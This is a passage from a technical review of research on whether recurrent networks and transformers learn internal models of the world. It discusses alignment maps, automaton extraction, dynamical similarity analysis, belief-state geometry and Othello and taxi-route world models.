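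Problems also arise with simple maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Their maps assigned ranges of activation in small groups of units to the values 0 and 1. Two different algorithms achieved perfect interchange accuracy, with a combined total of 159 alignments. The median number of perfect alignments was 8 in networks with two units per layer and about 3,700 in networks with five. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number but did not generally make the alignment unique.

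Some of this freedom is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can be several alignment maps between the same network and algorithm. Similarly, the road can be matched to the dial in four ways, one for each hour that could stand for phase 0, and all four describe the same cycle. But Méloux and colleagues' two algorithms take different intermediate steps, so they give conflicting accounts of how the network reaches its answer. Méloux and colleagues grant that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. The conflict does matter for a claim that the network contains one model of the world rather than another.

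### Which restrictions help?

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, often only rotations. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) follows this practice and takes high interchange accuracy to mean that the network faithfully implements the proposed algorithm. The restriction to linear maps blocks the lookup trick in the theorem, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that it does not exclude every spurious match.

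A hypothetical language model stores a number d, which is −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. It also stores a number s, which makes the next verb plural when it is positive. d has no effect on the verb, and s is always −1 in the test sentences because their subjects are all singular. A reversible linear map turns d and s into the pair d and s − d, which is −1 and 0 for a masculine sentence. If we swap in d = 1 from a feminine sentence and keep the second number at 0, s becomes 1 and the verb turns plural. Gender then appears to control whether the verb is plural, although only the map connects the two.

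Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a *parasite feature* in the language model Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions. Rotations alone had a weaker effect. They also prove that linear maps of this kind exist whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

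Gender doesn't determine whether an English verb is plural, but a variable that a network doesn't use can also look plausible. The language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy, and the same kind of map found a variable in it that seemed to represent the carried one. Removing the two dimensions that held this variable reduced accuracy only to 98.8 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model does not use the variable to add, but it is not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

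Removal is therefore a useful second check. Another is to see whether the swapped states are ones the network normally visits. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies interventions that push a network into states unlike those it normally visits, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues consider parasites a harmful case of this. However, the network may still visit an intervened state with other inputs, so an unusual state is a warning sign rather than a test.

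Penalizing complex maps is less restrictive than banning nonlinear ones, and a ban could hide real structure. But it is hard to decide how much added accuracy justifies a more complex map. Research on probes never settled that question, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled answer for alignment maps. They lean towards the linear results because these follow the model's own performance, but they cannot justify this preference formally. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' small networks either. Reporting accuracy for a range of map sizes, as Sutter and colleagues did during training, seems more informative than choosing one size.

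Tests on new inputs help if the inputs vary whatever the map might have memorized. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on held-out sentences that reused names from their training data, even for untrained models. When the test sentences contained only new names, accuracy was low.

An untrained network is the most direct baseline because it shows what the map can achieve without anything the network has learned. Geiger and colleagues tested this baseline and found that rotations could not raise accuracy above chance in small random networks, but could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A trained network's score is evidence of learning only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline. With Sutter and colleagues' eight-layer map, the baseline was 100 per cent, so the trained model could not exceed it.

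### Following a swap over time

These experiments all concern a single pass from input to output. The theorem covers only algorithms without loops and lets the map change from layer to layer. A recurrent network applies the same update at every step, so a researcher can require the same map at every step and watch what happens long after the swap. If someone changes the stored phase from 1 to 3 during an open-loop run, the network should continue with 0, 1 and 2. An unrestricted map would then have to yield a hidden state that leads to the whole series of correct outputs. A network that has not learned the road's cycle may have no such state. The theorem does not show how often a map could still succeed.

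The lamp panel fails this test. With the sensor connected, the next reading erases the change, and without it the panel never moves on.

The restrictions on maps carry over to a criterion about dynamics, with some differences. Linear maps still miss real structure, such as the quadratic relation between an alternating current and the cooler's internal model. But when the network's update is also linear, the claim that a linear map exists can easily turn out false, because any nontrivial match requires shared eigenvalues. For nonlinear maps, a natural approach is to penalize how much the map magnifies small disturbances, which would exclude the map that multiplied angles by 150. New inputs should include new starting states and runs longer than those used to fit the map.

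Untrained networks are an especially important baseline because a random recurrent network can already hold a copy of the process that drives it. On driven data, it may score as high as a trained network. But if its starting state stops mattering under any input, then holding the input constant will eventually erase the phase and any change a researcher made to it. A trained network that keeps the phase and continues to update it correctly while the input is constant does something this baseline can't.

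## What have tests on recurrent networks found?

The control-theoretic criterion applies most directly to recurrent networks. Most of the relevant experiments were done in computer science and neuroscience for other purposes, but each tests some part of the criterion: the map from hidden states to world states, the update, the open-loop run, or the network's use of what it stores.

### Automata extracted from networks

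Computer scientists often train networks on *regular languages*, sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognize by reading one symbol at a time. For example, an automaton with two states can accept exactly the strings with an even number of 1s. These languages are convenient test cases because researchers know the correct states and updates.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. One is whether a given string belongs to the language, which can be answered by running the trained network on the string. The other is whether a proposed automaton is correct. To answer that, they built a second automaton by dividing the network's hidden states into regions, starting with a single region. When the two automata disagreed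 about a string, the researchers ran the network on it. If the proposed automaton was wrong, they gave the string to L* as a counterexample. Otherwise the division was too coarse, and they split a region.

In 36 of 54 runs on randomly generated languages, this method recovered exactly the language the network was supposed to learn, with a limit of 30 seconds per run. An older method, which divides the range of every hidden unit into equal intervals, often produced automata with more than 60,000 states and did not finish in 1,000 seconds.

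The method also exposed mistakes that ordinary tests had missed. One network trained to recognize simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, yet it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Weiss and colleagues report that such cases were common.

These experiments test the network's outputs. The regions of hidden states help to find counterexamples, but the final automaton only has to classify strings as the network does. If the network recognizes a language perfectly, though, there must be a map from the hidden states it reaches to the states of the smallest automaton for that language. A hidden state determines how the network will classify every continuation of a string, and any two states of the smallest automaton classify some continuation differently. Each hidden state the network reaches therefore corresponds to exactly one automaton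 state, and the square commutes for every symbol, although the map could be very complicated.

### Do hidden states map onto an automaton?

In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) looked for a simple map from a network's hidden state to the state of an automaton for the same language. They trained networks on about 500 regular languages, whose smallest automata had up to 14 states, and fitted linear and nonlinear decoders to predict the automaton's state. The nonlinear decoders did no better than the linear ones. Neither kind was very accurate, and accuracy fell as the automata got larger.

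They then merged automaton states one pair at a time, always choosing the pair whose merger most improved the decoder's accuracy. A few mergers were usually enough to reach 90 per cent accuracy, fewer than when pairs were chosen at random. The mergers often made sense. In a language of simple email addresses, for example, an early merger joined two states that both read a run of letters from a to d, but at different places in the address.

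Michalenko and colleagues measured two kinds of accuracy. *Decoding accuracy* is the share of steps at which the decoder reads the correct merged state, so it tests only the map. *Transitional accuracy* also tests the update. To measure it, they decoded the hidden state to an unmerged automaton state, applied the automaton's update, merged the result, and compared it with the merged state decoded from the network's next hidden state.

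The four-phase road shows why the second measure is useful. Suppose a network stores only the slope it receives at each step. If we merge the two level phases, decoding accuracy is 100 per cent. But the unmerged decoder has to guess between the level phases, so it predicts the wrong next slope after one of them, and transitional accuracy is 75 per cent. A network that stores only whether the phase is odd or even scores 100 per cent on both measures once we merge the phases into odd and even, because a wrong guess between phases 0 and 2 doesn't affect the prediction.

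The networks generally scored well on both measures after a few mergers. However, Michalenko and colleagues chose the mergers by decoding accuracy alone, and the resulting automata can have several next states for the same symbol. Some of these automata may therefore not be quotients.

Michalenko and colleagues take the mergers as a sign that the networks had learned an abstraction of the automaton. But a network that gave two states of the smallest automaton the same hidden state would misclassify some string. So either the networks did merge states and would make such errors, or their hidden states differed in ways that the decoders missed. Michalenko and colleagues favour the first explanation because even a very large nonlinear decoder never fitted its training data perfectly. Weiss and colleagues found mistakes in seemingly perfect networks, which makes this explanation more plausible.

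### Comparing dynamics without a known world

Neuroscientists usually have no automaton to compare a network with, so they compare networks with each other or with recordings from brains. The strictest standard is *conjugacy*, which requires that all the states of two systems can be matched one to one so that matched states always update to matched states. *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) proposed *dynamical similarity analysis* (DSA) to measure how far two systems are from being conjugate.

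DSA starts by replacing each hidden state with a list of recent hidden states. It then compresses these lists to fewer numbers and fits a matrix A that predicts each compressed list from the previous one. For the four-phase road, the last two slopes already follow such a rule exactly, and A is a quarter turn. Nonlinear systems need longer lists. The justification comes from the *Koopman operator*, which describes how functions of a state change over time instead of the state itself. It is always linear, even if the system isn't, but it may involve infinitely many functions. (The cooler's squares and products of w₁ and w₂ were a case in which three functions were enough.)

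The last step compares the matrices of the two systems, A₁ and A₂. DSA searches for the rotation or reflection C that minimizes the size of

A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹.

If the result is zero, A₁C = CA₂, which is the equation TS = GT with T restricted to rotations and reflections.

Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks of several architectures to remember the most recent pulse, 1 or −1, on each of three channels. All the networks solve this task with eight stable hidden states, one for each combination of pulses. When they compared the shapes traced by the hidden states, the networks fell into groups by architecture. When they used DSA, nearly all the distances between networks were close to zero, and a classifier predicted a network's architecture from those distances hardly better than chance.

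Geometry can also make different systems look alike. Ostrow and colleagues compared three kinds of small noisy network that model how an animal accumulates evidence for a decision. The first has two stable states, the second has a line of stable states, and the third always returns to a single state. They used inputs that gave all three the same average trajectories, so a comparison of average shapes could not distinguish them. DSA separated them almost perfectly because it used individual noisy runs. After a small random push, the first system moves further away, the second stays where the push left it, and the third returns. The noisy runs therefore showed how each system updates from states that its average trajectory never visits.

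### Problems with dynamical similarity

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) show in *Beyond DSA* that a DSA distance of zero is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy. In one experiment, they took a system that moves a fixed fraction of the way towards a resting point at each step and relabelled its states with a smooth, wavy map. The relabelled system is conjugate to the original by construction, but the DSA distance, adjusted for matrix size, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8. DSA could not find the correct correspondence because it was not a rotation.

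Their example of the opposite mistake uses endless sequences of symbols that shift by one place at each step. The number of sequences that return to their start after n steps is 2ⁿ with two symbols and 3ⁿ with three, so no one-to-one map can match the two systems. Yet their Koopman operators are identical up to a rotation in infinitely many dimensions.

Godara and colleagues instead consider only matrices that come from an actual map between states. For each candidate map, they calculate the matrix P that translates measurements of one system into measurements of the other. They then calculate the commutation error, which is the size of PF − GP divided by the size of P, where F and G are the fitted updates. Dividing by the size of P prevents a map from scoring well just because P is small. In the experiment with the wavy map, the error never exceeded about 0.08. However, they tested the method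 only on simple systems with known equations, and the candidates always included the correct map. Anyone who applies it to a trained network must choose the class of maps without knowing the equations or whether the class includes a correct map.

DSA also treats every system as autonomous, so two similar networks can appear different because they receive different inputs. *InputDSA* (2026) extends the method to systems driven by inputs. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) applies it to reservoir networks in three reinforcement-learning environments, where a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The fitted model predicts the next hidden state as AV + Bs, where V is the present hidden state and s is the input. The comparison then has one term for the network's own dynamics and another for how inputs enter.

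A test for an internal model needs this separation, but ordinary data may not provide it. The lamp panel's next lamp is a function of its sensor reading, but on a normal drive it is also a function of the present lamp, because the phases always follow in the same order. A fit could therefore assign the rotation to A or to B with equal accuracy. To decide between them, researchers need inputs that vary independently of the hidden state. This is hard to arrange in reinforcement learning, because the network's own actions affect its next input.

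DSA can compare the updates of two networks, but a low distance doesn't show that either contains a model of the world. Conjugacy is also stricter than the criterion, since a network may contain an exact copy of the road alongside many unrelated variables. DSA is more useful for finding how many different solutions training produces. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) used it on networks trained to do modular arithmetic, the kind that counts the road's phases. Their architecture and training didn't favour oscillation, and only some of them learned to represent numbers by the phase of an oscillation. So we can't tell which dynamics to look for just from knowing that a network can count in cycles.

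### Networks that remember an angle

Suppose a network receives a direction as a brief input and must remember it. The outside process is a constant, like the slope in the cruise-control example. The ideal internal model is a *ring attractor*, a ring of hidden states, one for each angle. Every state on the ring stays fixed, and nearby states move towards the ring.

An exact ring attractor is extremely fragile. In *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) randomly changed the connections in a six-neuron model of how fruit flies track their heading. This split the continuous ring of resting states into 2 to 12 isolated ones. Other models broke up similarly, but in each case a ring-shaped invariant set remained, meaning a set that the state never leaves once it is there, and the state drifted slowly along it. Ságodi and colleagues explain this with a theorem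 from dynamical systems. If states move towards the ring fast enough, a small enough change to the update shifts the ring slightly but leaves it invariant.

They then trained networks with 64, 128 or 256 hidden units, using five combinations of architecture and activation function. One task was to remember the position of a target on a circle, and the other was to keep track of a heading from its angular velocity. After training, they ran the networks without input and looked for regions where the hidden state moved slowly. In all the solutions they describe, these slow states formed a ring. Most often, stable and unstable resting points alternated around the ring. Less often, the hidden state kept circulating on a doughnut-shaped surface around the ring.

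Of these experiments, this one tests the criterion most completely, because it covers the map, the update without input, and the open-loop run. Ságodi and colleagues prove that after t steps, the average distance from the original memory is at most t times the fastest drift on the ring. For example, if the fastest drift were 0.05 degrees per step, the average error would be at most 12.8 degrees after 256 steps, the length of the training task. The trained networks stayed within the bound and usually performed well over this period.

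Networks that were equally good at the trained task could differ greatly over longer periods. In a network with resting points, the remembered angle drifts to one of the stable points. With twelve evenly spaced stable points and the unstable points halfway between them, the final error could be as large as 15 degrees. Ságodi and colleagues found that the average final error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of resting points.

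Such a network does not model a constant angle by the exact criterion, because the angle it stores moves. But it does contain a coarser model that is exact. The unstable points divide the ring into twelve arcs, and without input the state never crosses from one arc to another. The network can therefore store indefinitely which arc contained the angle, though it gradually loses the angle's position within that arc.

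For the heading task, these runs show what happens when the animal's head is still. They don't show whether the update advances the ring states correctly for every angular velocity, and accurate outputs are only indirect evidence that it does. The analysis also did not swap one stored angle for another to test whether the output changed to match.

### Have trained controllers learned internal models?

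No published experiment appears to have tested whether a trained recurrent controller meets the conditions of the internal model principle. One reason may be that researchers have mostly used fixed-point analysis on networks trained for cognitive tasks, as reported in *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), a review of models of movement. Work on motor control has instead concentrated on how networks generate patterns of muscle activity.

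The closest case comes from *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025), in which Ger and Barak trained a 100-unit network to push a mass to a target using only the mass's position. Early in training, the network simply pushed against the current position, which made the mass swing further and further. Performance then stopped improving until changes in the recurrent weights allowed the network to infer the velocity and stabilize the mass. Ger and Barak call this stage "building a world model". In control theory, however, velocity belongs to the plant, and this task has no changing disturbance or reference signal for an internal model to copy.

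Their second task does have one. The network moved a cursor to follow a target whose motion was a sum of sinusoids, and it learned the frequencies one at a time, from low to high. With each new frequency, the eigenvalues of its recurrent weights changed in a way specific to that frequency.

We might expect this if training were adding oscillators to the network, but the linear theory makes a more precise prediction. If the controller receives only the error and must cope with changes in the plant, the p-copy condition requires sixteen numbers in its hidden state for four frequencies and two directions. The oscillations should also continue at the right frequencies when the error is held at zero. A change in the eigenvalues during learning is evidence about the update, but it does not establish either property.

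Lu and Liu (2019), in *A2*, analysed a recurrent network trained to hold an underwater platform in place against sinusoidal forces. They inserted networks that rounded its observations, actions and hidden states to a limited set of values, which reduced its reward by about 12 per cent. They grouped the 16,931 distinct hidden states into an automaton with 114 states. Six of these states occurred in at least 17 of 20 test runs, and in 14 runs the recurrent network settled into a repeating cycle among them, in step with the forces.

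It is unclear whether the cycle is an internal model. The forces were 30 to 50 per cent stronger than the platform's thrusters, so perfect regulation was impossible and Wonham's theorem doesn't apply. The automaton's transitions also depend on observations of the platform, which the disturbance was pushing back and forth, so the controller could have been following these observations, as the lamp panel follows its sensor. An open-loop run could help distinguish the two explanations.

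*A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (2023) describes methods suitable for testing whether a network contains an internal model. It locates the fixed points of a walking robot's network with the sensory input set to zero and calculates their eigenvalues. It also pushes the hidden state in chosen directions while the robot walks, to test whether those directions affect its behaviour. To identify an internal model, researchers would also have to compare the network's dynamics with those of a known disturbance.

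Integrators should be easier to find than oscillators, but the literature mainly describes engineers adding them. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) adds a form of integral action to learned controllers because they otherwise leave a lasting error. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) describes a controller, trained by reinforcement learning alone, that could not observe a disturbance and tracked imperfectly both before and after it. A controller with a built-in running total of error handled the disturbance well. These results suggest that training doesn't reliably produce an integrator, though a controller without memory could not store the running total that an integrator needs.

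Good performance alone does not show that a recurrent controller has learned an internal model. *Robust Recurrent Reinforcement Learning under Evolving Hidden Disturbances* (2023) reports that recurrent controllers can do better when they also receive their past actions, and that training on abstract disturbances that change over time helped them handle unfamiliar wheel slip in a simulated rover. These results are consistent with an internal model, but the experiments measure only performance.

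The hidden state of a controller may also correspond to something other than the disturbance. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue that it plays the role of the *co-state* in optimal control theory, which measures how a small change in the system's current state would affect total future cost. When they trained networks with an additional objective based on the co-state, the hidden states carried information about it that a linear decoder could not get from the environment's state alone. The two interpretations are compatible, since future costs can depend on a disturbance that is still to come. But a researcher who looked only for a copy of the disturbance could miss the co-state. Even after finding it, they would still have to check whether the part that depends on the disturbance has its own update.

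## What have tests on transformers found?

A transformer has no loop that carries a hidden state from one step to the next. Information moves from earlier token positions to later ones only as it passes from one layer to the next. A transformer that tracked a changing world by computing each state from the previous one would therefore need a layer for every step, so with 8 layers it could follow only 8 steps. Yet researchers can often read the world's state from a transformer's activations after dozens of steps. Most of them read it from the *residual stream*, the list of numbers at each position to which every layer adds its output, although a transformer's state can be defined in other ways.

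### Beliefs about a hidden process

A network that predicts a sequence usually cannot observe the process that generates it. At best, it can assign a probability to each possible hidden state of that process and update these probabilities as tokens arrive. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers represent such probabilities.

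The data came from *hidden Markov models*, which are Markov chains with hidden states that produce a visible token at each step. The main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the process has a 90 per cent chance of staying in its state and a 5 per cent chance of moving to each of the others. It then produces the token that matches its new state 85 per cent of the time and each of the other tokens 7.5 per cent of the time.

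The probabilities that an ideal observer assigns to the hidden states are the observer's *belief state*, η. When token x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state

η' = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that the process moves from state i to state j and produces x. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For example, an observer who starts with equal probabilities and sees A assigns 85, 7.5 and 7.5 per cent to the three states. If B follows, the probabilities become about 36, 59 and 5 per cent.

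This update is deterministic once the token is known, so the commuting square applies even though the hidden process is random. The observer's belief state takes the place of the world's state.

Each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state. The updates for tokens A, B and C each shrink the triangle into a smaller one near a different corner. Every further token shrinks the result again, so the belief states form a fractal.

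Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token and fitted a linear map from its 64 final activations to the belief states. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, and controls make it unlikely that the map itself created the pattern. The fractal took shape gradually during training, and a map fitted to 20 per cent of the data also worked on the other 80 per cent. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, the newly fitted map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

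A second process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. It has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next token. The transformer represented these belief states well across all its layers together, but not in any single layer. Distances between the representations closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), and matched distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The transformer had kept distinctions that matter only for tokens after the next one, so its internal model is emergent in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense.

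Shai and colleagues point out that they did not test whether the transformer carries out Bayesian updates. Accurate readings alone are enough to make the square nearly commute on ordinary data, so that result would not show that the transformer carries them out.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained 15 small transformers on processes with four hidden states, varying how informative the tokens were about the state. A linear probe recovered the belief states about as well from untrained transformers as from trained ones. Using only the last four tokens worked as well or better.

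X also sorted the activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the hidden states and estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often each cluster followed another. With informative tokens, the error in these probabilities was 0.114 for trained networks, 0.120 for untrained ones and 0.379 for shuffled labels. Training lowered the error from 0.271 to 0.221 when the tokens were moderately informative. With uninformative tokens, neither kind of network did better than chance. A good score would not show that the network produces the transitions itself, since the lamp panel would also score well.

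### A sum in place of a chain of updates

A Bayesian update starts from the previous belief state, but a transformer's first attention layer receives only the tokens. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how one-layer transformers work around this on versions of Mess3. They found that attention starts from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states and adds, for each token, the change that token would justify if it were the only one observed.

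In one version, the process moves to each of the other states with a probability of 15 per cent, and the matching token appears 60 per cent of the time. After token A and then token B, adding the corrections gives probabilities of 34.7, 52.7 and 12.7 per cent, while the exact Bayesian probabilities are 31.6, 51.3 and 17.1 per cent. Across all sequences, the sums form a fractal with a different shape from the exact one, and the rest of the layer then transforms it into the correct shape.

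The world's dynamics appear in this network's attention rather than in an update. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, the correction for a token is multiplied by 1 − 3x for every step since the token appeared. This factor is an eigenvalue of the hidden process's transition matrix, and the network's attention to earlier tokens faded at almost exactly this rate.

When x is above one third, the eigenvalue is negative, so the corrections must alternate in sign. Attention weights cannot be negative, and a transformer with a single *attention head* (a component that gathers information from earlier positions) represented the belief states incompletely. In a transformer with two heads, one head added corrections and the other subtracted them, as the theory predicted.

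In a one-layer transformer, later positions cannot use an earlier belief state, because the layer computes that state only after attention has finished. Changing the belief state at one position would therefore not affect any later one. The belief states read from the network follow Bayes' rule from position to position, but no part of the network turns one belief state into the next.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, extended this research to two interacting agents, where each agent's actions are the other's observations. They proved that an observer's beliefs about the two agents stay separate if they started out independent. If beliefs about one agent cover 3 possibilities and beliefs about the other cover 6, storing them separately takes 7 numbers instead of 17. In Ehrlich and colleagues' transformers, linear probes recovered the beliefs about each agent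 almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) had already reported separate representations for processes that do not interact.

They then replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence. This closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the original prediction and the one Bayes' rule gives for the new combination of beliefs. Mixtures of the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions, although some processes did not respond well to such edits. The experiment is good evidence that transformers use these beliefs, but it measured only the next prediction, so it does not show whether the network would then update the inserted belief correctly.

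### Parity without steps

A network can also compute an automaton's state without following its steps. Suppose a stored bit starts at 0 and flips whenever the input is 1. After each of the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, its values are 1, 1, 0, 1. A recurrent network can update the bit after each input. A transformer can instead count the 1s so far at each position, which gives 1, 1, 2, 3, and check whether each count is odd. One layer is enough, since attention can count for all positions at once and the rest of the layer can check the counts.

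Both methods give the correct bit at every position, so the square commutes for both, but they respond differently to an intervention. If someone changes the bit after the second input from 1 to 0, the network that flips a stored bit then gives 1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1. The counting network still gives 0 and 1 because it never uses its earlier answers.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, call a solution a *shortcut* if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the length of the input. They prove that every finite automaton has one. Their construction combines actions before applying them to a state. For example, flipping a bit twice is the same as doing nothing, whatever the bit was. One layer can combine neighbouring actions into pairs, the next can combine the pairs into fours, and so on. Seven layers are therefore enough for 100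 inputs.

Transformers can simulate many automata with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. For the four-phase road with commands to move forward or back, the network can count the commands and take the remainder after division by 4. Tracking rearrangements of five objects is an exception, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

Liu and colleagues found that shallow transformers trained in the ordinary way learned shortcuts for a wide variety of automata. These shortcuts often failed on sequences of unfamiliar length. For example, a counting network trained only on short sequences may never have learned whether 41 is odd. Transformers learned a stepwise solution more easily when they were trained to write down intermediate states.

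Writing out states also helps models with long sequences. *Debugging code world models* (2026) tested language models that predict how a program's variables change. The task was to track rearrangements of five objects. Most failures on long sequences happened because the model wrote the wrong action. When the researchers supplied the correct action at each step, the models tracked the state reliably for hundreds of steps. These models do compute each state from the previous one, but the computation runs through the written text as well as the network.

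### How language models track rearrangements

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) investigated which procedure language models learn when they write down only the resulting states. They trained models, mainly a version of Pythia with 160 million parameters, to give the current arrangement after every step in a sequence of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects.

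Li, Guo and Andreas predicted the internal patterns that several possible procedures would produce. If a model simulated the steps in order, each additional layer would make the arrangement readable at one more position. If it combined neighbouring actions, the number of readable positions would double with each layer. They tested these predictions with probes and with an intervention that changed the first action and then restored the original activations for part of the sequence. Both tests showed the doubling pattern, and neither gave evidence of step-by-step simulation. They caution that a model could show these patterns and still use a somewhat different procedure.

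In some models, the early layers computed only whether the arrangement took an odd or even number of swaps to reach, and later layers worked out the rest. Models that differed only in the order of their training data could learn different procedures.

This odd-or-even property is an exact quotient of the arrangements because every swap flips it, whatever the arrangement. In the models with the extra stage, the six arrangements of three objects formed a triangular prism in activation space, with the odd arrangements on one triangle and the even ones on the other. As sequences grew longer than those in training, these models got the full arrangement wrong before they got the odd-or-even property wrong, so they still had a coarser model of the world after losing the detailed one.

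A criterion for transformers must therefore specify whether it is enough for successive readings to follow the world's rule or whether the network must compute each state from the one before. A counting network models the stored bit under the first version but not the second. The second, stricter version seems closer to control theory, and under it a change to the stored state should carry over to later steps.

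### The Othello network

The best-known claim that a transformer contains a world model concerns Othello, a board game in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs trapped between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games, given only as lists of moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. The error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when they picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, so the network had not simply memorized games.

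A probe with one hidden layer read the contents of the board from the activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent per tile at the best layer, compared with about 25 per cent for an untrained network. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that this was because the network labels discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes worked too when they used those labels.

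The choice of labels also changes the world's update rule. An unflipped disc keeps its colour but switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn, while a flipped disc changes colour but keeps its "mine" or "yours" label. A researcher who tested transitions with the wrong labels could conclude that the network had no update rule when it had one that used the other labels.

To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one tile. The network's predictions then shifted towards moves legal on the altered board. They had to repeat the edit at successive layers, because later layers otherwise drew on unedited activations and partly restored the original board. This shows that the represented board affects the predicted next move, but not that the network calculates the next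 board from it.

Later studies have strengthened the evidence that the board is readable. Yuan and Søgaard tested seven language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) and reported up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe can read the board even from a one-layer version of the network. That network cannot have updated a board it computed at an earlier move, because its only attention layer reads the moves directly.

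The network has only eight layers, so it cannot simulate a whole game one move at a time either, since a game can last 60 moves. Researchers who later examined its components found many independent rules, each determining a small part of the board. They could not exclude a more general algorithm alongside these rules, but their best guess was that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual account as a two-step procedure in which the network updates its board and then predicts legal moves. Here "updates" could mean either revising the previous board or assembling the board afresh from the list of moves each time, which can also produce a correct board after every move.

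### Do internal transitions follow the world's?

Two studies from 2026 test transitions more directly. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examines a 48-layer transformer that Keyon Vafa and colleagues had trained on random taxi rides through Manhattan. The network receives a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "south-west". Vafa and colleagues had reconstructed a street map from its outputs, found many impossible streets, and concluded that the network had not learned the real map.

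Beckmann and colleagues found a characteristic pattern of activations for each of 4,516 intersections. They then inserted the pattern for one intersection, gave the network a move and checked which pattern grew most at the next position. The correct next intersection came first for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3 per cent. This is an interventional version of the commuting square, because the researchers set the internal state before the network processed the move. A network that worked only from its list of moves would fail. The test covers only one step, so it does not show how quickly errors would build up over a longer route.

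The network also relies on its earlier positions during ordinary rides. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, a decoder identified the current intersection 99.8 per cent of the time. Removing information about all earlier positions reduced this to 14.8 per cent, while removing information about earlier moves barely affected it. Keeping information about only the most recent earlier position gave an accuracy of 60.0 per cent, and keeping the last six gave 91.7 per cent. So the network seems to carry a running estimate of its position, unlike the models that Li, Guo and Andreas studied. But it cannot always advance this estimate by just one move per layer, because rides can last up to 99 moves and it has only 48 layers.

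The tangled map may instead arise because the patterns for different intersections overlap, so the network can treat one intersection as another when the signal for the current position is weak. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of difficult rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. A network can therefore have mostly correct transitions and still produce impossible routes because it applies them to the wrong state.

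Training strongly affects what linear probes can recover from a network's activations. Probes predicted the next intersection in 89.2 per cent of cases for the network trained on random walks, but in only 23.5 per cent for a smaller one trained on shortest routes. Among networks of equal size trained on random walks, also training the network to predict its own next activations raised the figure from 81.9 to 94.8 per cent.

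Yang applied the stricter test to the language model Qwen3-4B with containers of coloured liquid, using a linear map plus a constant for each action. An error of 0 means a perfect prediction, and an error of 1 is as bad as predicting no change. At layer 28, the average error for a single action on new containers was 0.52. When Yang applied the maps for two actions in succession, the error rose to 0.81. A single map fitted directly to both actions had an error of 0.44, so the limits of such maps do not fully explain the poor result.

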